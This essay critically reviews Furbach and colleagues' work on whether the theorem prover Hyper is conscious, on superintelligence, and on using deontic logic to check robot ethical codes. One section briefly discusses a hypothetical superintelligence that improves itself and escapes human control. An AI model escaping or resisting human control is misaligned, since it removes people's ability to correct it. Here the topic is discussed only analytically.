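Tononi compares a person who reports whether a screen is light or dark with a photodiode that does the same. The diode has two possible states, while the brain has vastly many. A megapixel camera also has vastly many states, but its pixels do not affect each other as the parts of a brain do. Tononi's measure, Φ, captures how much information a system integrates through causal interactions among its parts, and a higher Φ means more consciousness. To calculate Φ, one divides a set of elements in two, feeds random noise into one half and measures how much the other half responds.

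Barthelmeß and colleagues say that one could, at least in theory, determine Φ for Hyper and its knowledge base, but they give no figure. They treat the links between facts and the similarities between words as the network. That is questionable, because a stored fact about dogs does not act on a stored fact about bones until a program reads them both, which makes the knowledge base more like the camera than the brain in this respect.

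They match each part of the imagined theater in Baars's theory to a part of the system. The branch Hyper is extending is the stage, the knowledge base is the audience, and the control program is the director behind the scenes. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) allows a stricter test because it lists three processes the theory requires: uptake, which selects what enters the workspace; processing within it; and broadcast, which sends the contents to a wide range of specialized modules working in parallel.

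Hyper does well on the first two, since a selection step chooses the facts and the prover works on them. It does badly on broadcast because it has no modules for sight, movement or anything similar, and its results go back only to the program that selects more facts.

Barthelmeß and colleagues use that loop to simulate mind wandering with Hyper. They start with the sentence about a dog chewing on a bone, select related knowledge and let Hyper draw inferences for 30 seconds. In their example, this produced 122 terms, from "calcium" to "barking". The program groups the terms by meaning and ranks the groups by how close they are to the starting words. It then starts again from the middle group, so that it moves away from the topic without losing all connection to it. One run went from the dog to animals, gardening, lawns, the weather, thunder, clouds and finally water. With other settings, it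 went from the dog to fur, coats and then fashion.

The chains look like daydreaming, but the researchers tried many settings and inspected the results by hand, and they call the work a first feasibility study. A program could produce similar chains by stepping from word to word in a table of similarities, and few people would call that program conscious.

It is also unclear what kind of consciousness they mean. In 2021 Barthelmeß and Furbach wrote that AI systems, which are not living things, lack phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. They would still grant such systems a degree of awareness if one accepts Patrick Spät's "gradual panpsychism", in which even electrons have rudimentary mental properties. But they also say that Tononi's theory locates the seat of felt qualities, and *A Case for AI Consciousness* reads Baars's theory as covering felt experience too. If these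 theories apply to Hyper, Barthelmeß and Furbach cannot easily grant it awareness while denying that it has feelings.

Albrecht Kiel of the University of Konstanz doubts the starting point of Furbach's 2024 article. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence Against the Backdrop of an Adequately Differentiated Anthropology* (2024), he notes that Baars's theory is one among several, and that J. W. Dalton called it an "unfinished theatre" because it left out the role of conscious experience.

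Interest in machine consciousness is no longer eccentric. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers in 2023 gave conscious AI within a decade about a 25% chance, and Tononi's theory may imply that some current systems are already slightly conscious. But that theory attributes slight consciousness too widely to set Hyper apart.

### Superintelligence

Whether a machine is dangerous doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. A system could be beyond anyone's control without feeling anything, and a slightly conscious Hyper would threaten nobody. Barthelmeß and Furbach nonetheless approach the danger through machines' likeness to humans. After discussing machines that learn, follow morals and may be conscious, they ask whether humanity, "the crown of creation", is getting competition and whether people should be afraid.

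The earlier essay on Asimov ends with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by about 2045, when technology outruns human understanding and people merge with machines. Barthelmess and Furbach remark that their whole discussion may then no longer matter, "if we believe Ray Kurzweil", and ask what will distinguish such augmented humans from robots. They do not say whether they believe him, or whether the merger would be good or bad.

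The 2021 article describes a more threatening singularity, the point at which a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, emerges, improves itself and escapes human control. Barthelmeß and Furbach say that researchers worth taking seriously predict this. They report Kurzweil's prediction that computers will be able to emulate a whole human brain by 2029 and that such systems will have radically rebuilt themselves by 2045, after which the superintelligence will spread through the universe.

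They think this sounds like science fiction and compare it with the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who believed that humanity, the universe and God were moving toward union at an "Omega Point". The comparison fits Kurzweil's cosmic ending, but it does not bear on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

They never directly answer their own question about fear. They think most AI researchers want AI that supports people and cooperates with them, as translation apps and driver assistance already do, and they then turn to the effects on jobs. But researchers may not end up building what they want. The article concludes that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. This doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that people remain in charge, and they would not be in charge if a superintelligence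 had escaped their control.

They come closest to describing a global catastrophe when they discuss weapons. They mention a campaign that warns of accidental nuclear war, and add that people can hardly control or correct AI-based decision systems because the systems leave so little time to react. The danger they describe is a fast and faulty machine in a military chain of command, which doesn't have to be superintelligent.

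Neither text discusses existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, and neither do the paper on Hyper's consciousness or Furbach's 2024 article. In the exchange with Kiel, it is Kiel who brings up "dystopian fears" about AI, and he thinks clearer concepts could counter them. These writings therefore give no grounds for saying that Furbach either warns of extinction from AI or dismisses the idea. The remark "No real menace by robots" was about Asimov's laws and the machines of 2013.

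## Checking a robot's ethical code with a theorem prover

Barthelmess and Furbach saw no need to teach robots moral rules, but at about the same time Furbach was studying how a computer could check such rules. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) translated ethical codes into input for the theorem prover Hyper, which could then determine whether a code contradicts itself and what follows from it. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) also presented the robot example in a separate short paper, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*.

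They took that example from *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), in which Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello wanted robots to perform only actions that are provably permissible under a code people have selected. Bringsjord and his colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough, because a robot can behave well in every trial and still misbehave in the next situation. A proof covers every situation that fits its premises.

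### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds two symbols to ordinary logic. □P means that P is obligatory, and ◇P means that P is permitted. Something is permitted exactly when its opposite is not obligatory, so ◇P is short for ¬□¬P, where ¬ means "not".

Logicians explain these symbols using possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, in which each basic sentence is either true or false. Some worlds are "reachable" from the actual one, and in deontic logic these are the ideal worlds, where everything happens as it should. □P is true if P holds in all of them, and ◇P is true if P holds in at least one. If nurses ought to wash their hands, they do so in every ideal world, even if they don't in the actual one.

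The logic also has an axiom, □P → ◇P, which means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. This rules out contradictory duties. If P and ¬P were both obligatory, then by the axiom P would be permitted, which means that ¬P would not be obligatory, a contradiction. In terms of worlds, the axiom guarantees that there is always at least one ideal world, and no world can contain both P and ¬P.

There are two ways to write a conditional duty such as "if the patient is in pain, the robot ought to bring medication". P → □Q means that if P is true, Q is obligatory, while □(P → Q) means it is obligatory that Q is true if P is. Furbach and colleagues prefer the first, because with the second a prover cannot derive a duty to bring medication from the fact that the patient is in pain.

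### From norms to Hyper

Hyper does not read deontic logic, so the formulas go through a description logic, a language for classes of things and the relations between them. If r is the relation "has as a child", then ∀r.Doctor describes people whose children are all doctors, and ∃r.Doctor describes people with at least one child who is a doctor. If the things are worlds and r leads from a world to its ideal worlds, ∀r and ∃r express exactly obligation and permission. The procedure is then mechanical:

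1. Someone writes the norms as formulas of deontic logic.
2. Every □ becomes ∀r and every ◇ becomes ∃r. The axiom becomes the statement that every world has at least one world reachable from it.
3. A program turns the result into clauses, the if-then rules that Hyper uses. For example, □¬s ("stealing is forbidden") becomes a rule that a contradiction follows if s holds in any world reachable from the starting world.
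4. The user adds the denial of whatever the code is supposed to guarantee, and Hyper tests whether all the clauses can be true together. If they cannot, the code does guarantee it.

This description logic is simpler than full first-order logic, and Hyper can always answer the question given enough time and memory. This helps a designer because a definite "no" shows that the code has a gap.

### Two robots in a hospital

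Bringsjord and colleagues set their story in an intensive care unit in 2020, then 14 years away. One patient is on life support but recovering, and a robot could end that support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The other patient is in fair condition but needs a very expensive drug for extreme pain, and a second robot could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

Furbach and colleagues write *term* for the first robot ending life support and *delay* for the second robot delaying the medication. People can put any of four codes into force:

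- **J**, a harsh utilitarian code, requires the first robot to end life support: J → □term.
- **J*** includes J and also requires the second robot to delay the medication: J* → J and J* → □delay.
- **O**, which is closer to common sense, forbids the delay: O → □¬delay.
- **O*** includes O and also forbids ending life support: O* → O and O* → □¬term.

Four more rules grade the outcomes, and they hold in the ideal worlds as well as the actual one.

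| Life support | Pain medication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | Delayed | −!! (worst) |
| Ended | On time | −! |
| Continued | Delayed | − |
| Continued | On time | +!! (best) |

Hyper tests whether O* guarantees the best outcome by looking for a contradiction among all these rules, the statement that O* is in force, and the formula ◇¬(+!!), which means that the best outcome does not occur in some ideal world. Since O* is in force, so is O, and therefore the second robot delivers the medication on time in every ideal world. O* also forbids ending life support, so the first robot continues it in every ideal world. Both robots therefore act this way in the ideal world where the best outcome supposedly does not occur. But by the last row of the table, the best outcome then does occur. This contradiction shows that O* guarantees the best outcome.

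O alone does not guarantee +!!. In a world where the second robot brings the medication on time and the first robot ends life support, neither robot breaks a duty under O, which does not cover life support, so the world counts as ideal. But its outcome is −!, and nothing in the rules makes +!! true there. J and J* fail too, and J* makes both misdeeds obligatory.

Furbach and colleagues say the result shows that the best outcome "will come to pass" under O*. The proof shows only that it *ought* to come to pass, since it is about ideal worlds. The rules do not logically rule out the first robot breaking its duty and ending life support in the actual world. Bringsjord and colleagues address this by explicitly assuming that the robots carry out their strictest obligations. The simplified version omits that assumption, and whether a real robot would meet it depends on its engineering.

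The simplified version also does not specify who has a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues use a richer logic, which can express that a particular robot ought to see to it that something happens. They say that any system for governing robots needs agents and actions, which standard deontic logic lacks. Furbach and colleagues cite an assertion that the richer logic is not essentially different. The simplification does no harm in this example, because each action belongs to one robot. But if either robot could deliver the medication, a formula meaning that it ought to arrive would not specify which robot had to bring it.

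Hyper took 2.596 seconds to show the contradiction, nearly all of it spent translating the problem into clauses. Once it had the clauses, it needed only 0.048 seconds. Pellet, a program built for description logic, took 2.548 seconds, so the translation left Hyper only slightly slower on a problem that a person can solve on paper. These times are almost no guide to how long a realistic code would take. Bringsjord and colleagues thought that a robot's code, together with the facts about its surroundings, might run to as many as four million formulas.

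### The thief and his punishment

The second example is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It concerns duties that arise only when somebody has broken another duty. Furbach and colleagues compare three ways of writing it, with *s* for "he steals" and *p* for "he receives punishment".

| Sentence | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ought not to steal. | □¬s | □¬s | □¬s |
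| He steals. | s | s | s |
| If he steals, he ought to receive punishment. | s → □p | □(s → p) | s → □p |
| If he does not steal, he ought not to receive it. | □(¬s → ¬p) | □(¬s → ¬p) | ¬s → □¬p |

In ordinary language the four sentences fit together, and none of them follows from the others. A good formalization should keep both properties.

The first version is inconsistent. He steals, so he ought to be punished (□p). But in every ideal world he does not steal and people who do not steal go unpunished, so he ought not to be punished (□¬p). These two duties together violate the axiom. Hyper found the contradiction in 0.03 seconds, or 1.749 seconds including translation.

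The second version is consistent, but its third sentence is redundant. If he never steals in an ideal world, then "if he steals, he receives punishment" is automatically true there, and so is "if he steals, he receives a medal". To detect such redundancy with Hyper, the user replaces the suspect sentence with its negation and checks whether a contradiction results. The second version also still implies □¬p, the wrong conclusion that the thief ought not to be punished.

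In the third version, the fourth sentence is redundant. Its "if" part is false because the thief does steal, and in this logic a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. Furbach and colleagues still favor this version because it is consistent and correctly implies that the thief ought to be punished.

But it has a strange consequence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls the "pragmatic oddity". In the encyclopedia's example, you break a promise, and the same pattern implies that you ought to keep the promise and also apologize for breaking it. For the thief, it implies that in every ideal world he does not steal and is punished anyway.

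Robots will work with people who break rules, so a robot's code has to cover what the robot should do after someone has done wrong. Standard deontic logic has trouble with such cases. Bringsjord and colleagues tell Chisholm's puzzle about a surgeon who fails to perform a lifesaving operation, and list it as one of three problems that threaten their own program.

Furbach and Schon (2014) also used the logic to model human reasoning. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, they treated the rule in the Wason card task as a norm and used Hyper to determine whether a card needs turning over. They suggest that people do better with the rule about beer because they already have a mental model of a world that follows it, but have to construct one for the rule about vowels.

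### What the method leaves to people

Hyper can prove what follows from a code, but people still have to choose the code. Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately express no preference among ethical theories. They accept that their approach is "impotent" if humans cannot formulate a code for the robots.

The prover does not rank the outcomes either. Hyper treats +!! and −!! as arbitrary names, so if somebody swapped them, it would prove that O* guarantees −!!. It also cannot recognize that a patient is in pain, or that pulling out a certain plug counts as ending life support. Someone or something else must first establish such facts, which may be the hardest part in a real hospital.

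The codes have to be checked for consistency before Hyper is used to prove that they guarantee an outcome. If J and O* were both in force, the first robot would have to end life support and also not end it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Hyper could then prove that the codes guarantee the best outcome and also that they guarantee the worst.

Standard deontic logic has other well-known problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists more than a dozen puzzles. Several come from the rule that a duty to bring about P implies a duty to bring about anything that follows logically from P. Uzquiano discusses this rule in *Deontic Logic*. If it ought to be the case that a patient is injured and a robot helps him, the rule implies that the patient ought to be injured. Similarly, a duty to deliver the medication implies a duty to deliver it or throw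 it away.

Furbach and colleagues acknowledged several limitations of deontic logic and wanted to use more recent formalisms. In particular, they planned to combine it with defeasible logic, in which an exception or a stronger rule can override a rule.

### Later work

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2020) presents LogiKEy, a framework that lets users experiment with the choice of logic. It expresses many deontic logics within higher-order logic, a very expressive language for which good provers already exist. The framework has three layers: the logics, the ethical or legal theories written in them, and the applications. If a theory gives absurd results, the user can change the logic it is written in.

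Their example comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has not, it must erase the data. A separate agreement requires it to keep data it has processed lawfully. Here the company has processed some data unlawfully. Using standard deontic logic, the prover derived that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase them, and that somebody ought to kill Mary, who is unconnected to the case.

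The rules in this test follow the pattern of the first version of the thief puzzle, so a contradiction was certain. The third pattern would have saved Mary, but the data would then be lawfully processed and still erased in every ideal world.

Benzmüller and colleagues switched to Lennart Åqvist's System E, which ranks worlds from better to worse. In this system, "Q is obligatory given P" means that Q holds in the best of the worlds where P holds. In the thief's case, the best worlds overall contain neither theft nor punishment, while the best worlds with a theft contain punishment. These statements are about different sets of worlds, so they don't contradict each other. With System E, the program found a situation that satisfies all the data protection rules and another in which nobody has a duty to kill Mary.

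The drawback of this flexibility is that higher-order logic is undecidable, so a proof search may never end. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this is often not a problem in practice.

In LogiKEy, a person still has to write the formulas, but more recent work uses language models for this. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses them to translate legal texts into a logic with exceptions and priorities among rules, much like the combination that Furbach's group had planned. *DeonticBench* (2026) is a set of test problems about applying rules, each with a reference program in the logic programming language Prolog.

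Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested such a combination on 103 arguments, many from medical ethics. A language model translated each argument into logic and a prover checked it. If the proof failed, the model was told where and could revise the argument up to three times. Of the four logics they compared, standard deontic logic did best, despite its paradoxes. Using it, GPT-4o, now an old model, produced a valid argument in 77.67% of cases. The more sophisticated deontic logics led to more syntax errors.

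But a valid argument may rest on a premise that the model has just added. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, lifesaving treatment, and the task is to prove that one ought to give it. After the first attempt failed, GPT-4o added a rule that one ought to give the treatment when its benefit is the main consideration and the reason against it no longer applies. The rule is sensible but comes close to restating the conclusion. The prover can confirm that the conclusion follows from the rule but not that the rule is right, so unless someone reviews such additions, the language model is writing part of the ethical code.

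### Do the logic papers contradict the essay?

Asimov's laws appear as an example of robot ethics in the paper by Furbach and colleagues, in their short robot paper, and in the paper by Furbach and Schon. None of these papers includes an attempt to formalize the laws or cites Furbach's earlier essay arguing that robots do not need to learn them.

Formalizing Asimov's laws would take more than standard deontic logic. Bringsjord and colleagues write out part of the First Law: for every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure that human, the robot ought to see to it that the state of affairs does not come about. Stating this requires a logic that can refer to all robots and all humans and specify who has the duty. The ranking of the laws is also difficult to formalize. If someone orders a robot to hit a person, the First Law forbids it, but the Second Law would require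 it if it had no exception for orders that conflict with the First. The axiom □P → ◇P makes that conflict a contradiction, so a programmer would have to write every exception into the rules or use a logic with priorities.

The two positions are compatible if the checking is done during design, because the robot itself then doesn't need to contain Hyper or the ethical code that Hyper tests. The method could even support the essay, in which Barthelmess and Furbach say that a machine's design sometimes makes Asimov's laws "implicit consequences" of what it does. A theorem prover tests whether a conclusion follows from premises, so an engineer could describe a car's braking functions as premises and check whether they imply that the car stops for any pedestrian it detects.

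The hospital example is harder to reconcile with the essay because it comes close to teaching a robot moral rules. The hospital's robots have to obey an ethical code, and Bringsjord and colleagues want a proof that each meaningful action is permissible before a robot performs it. A lane assistant doesn't need moral rules, but the designers of a machine that could end a patient's life support would need to remove that ability or give the machine rules about when to use it. The essay considers cars, aircraft and weapons, but no machine that has to make such a choice.
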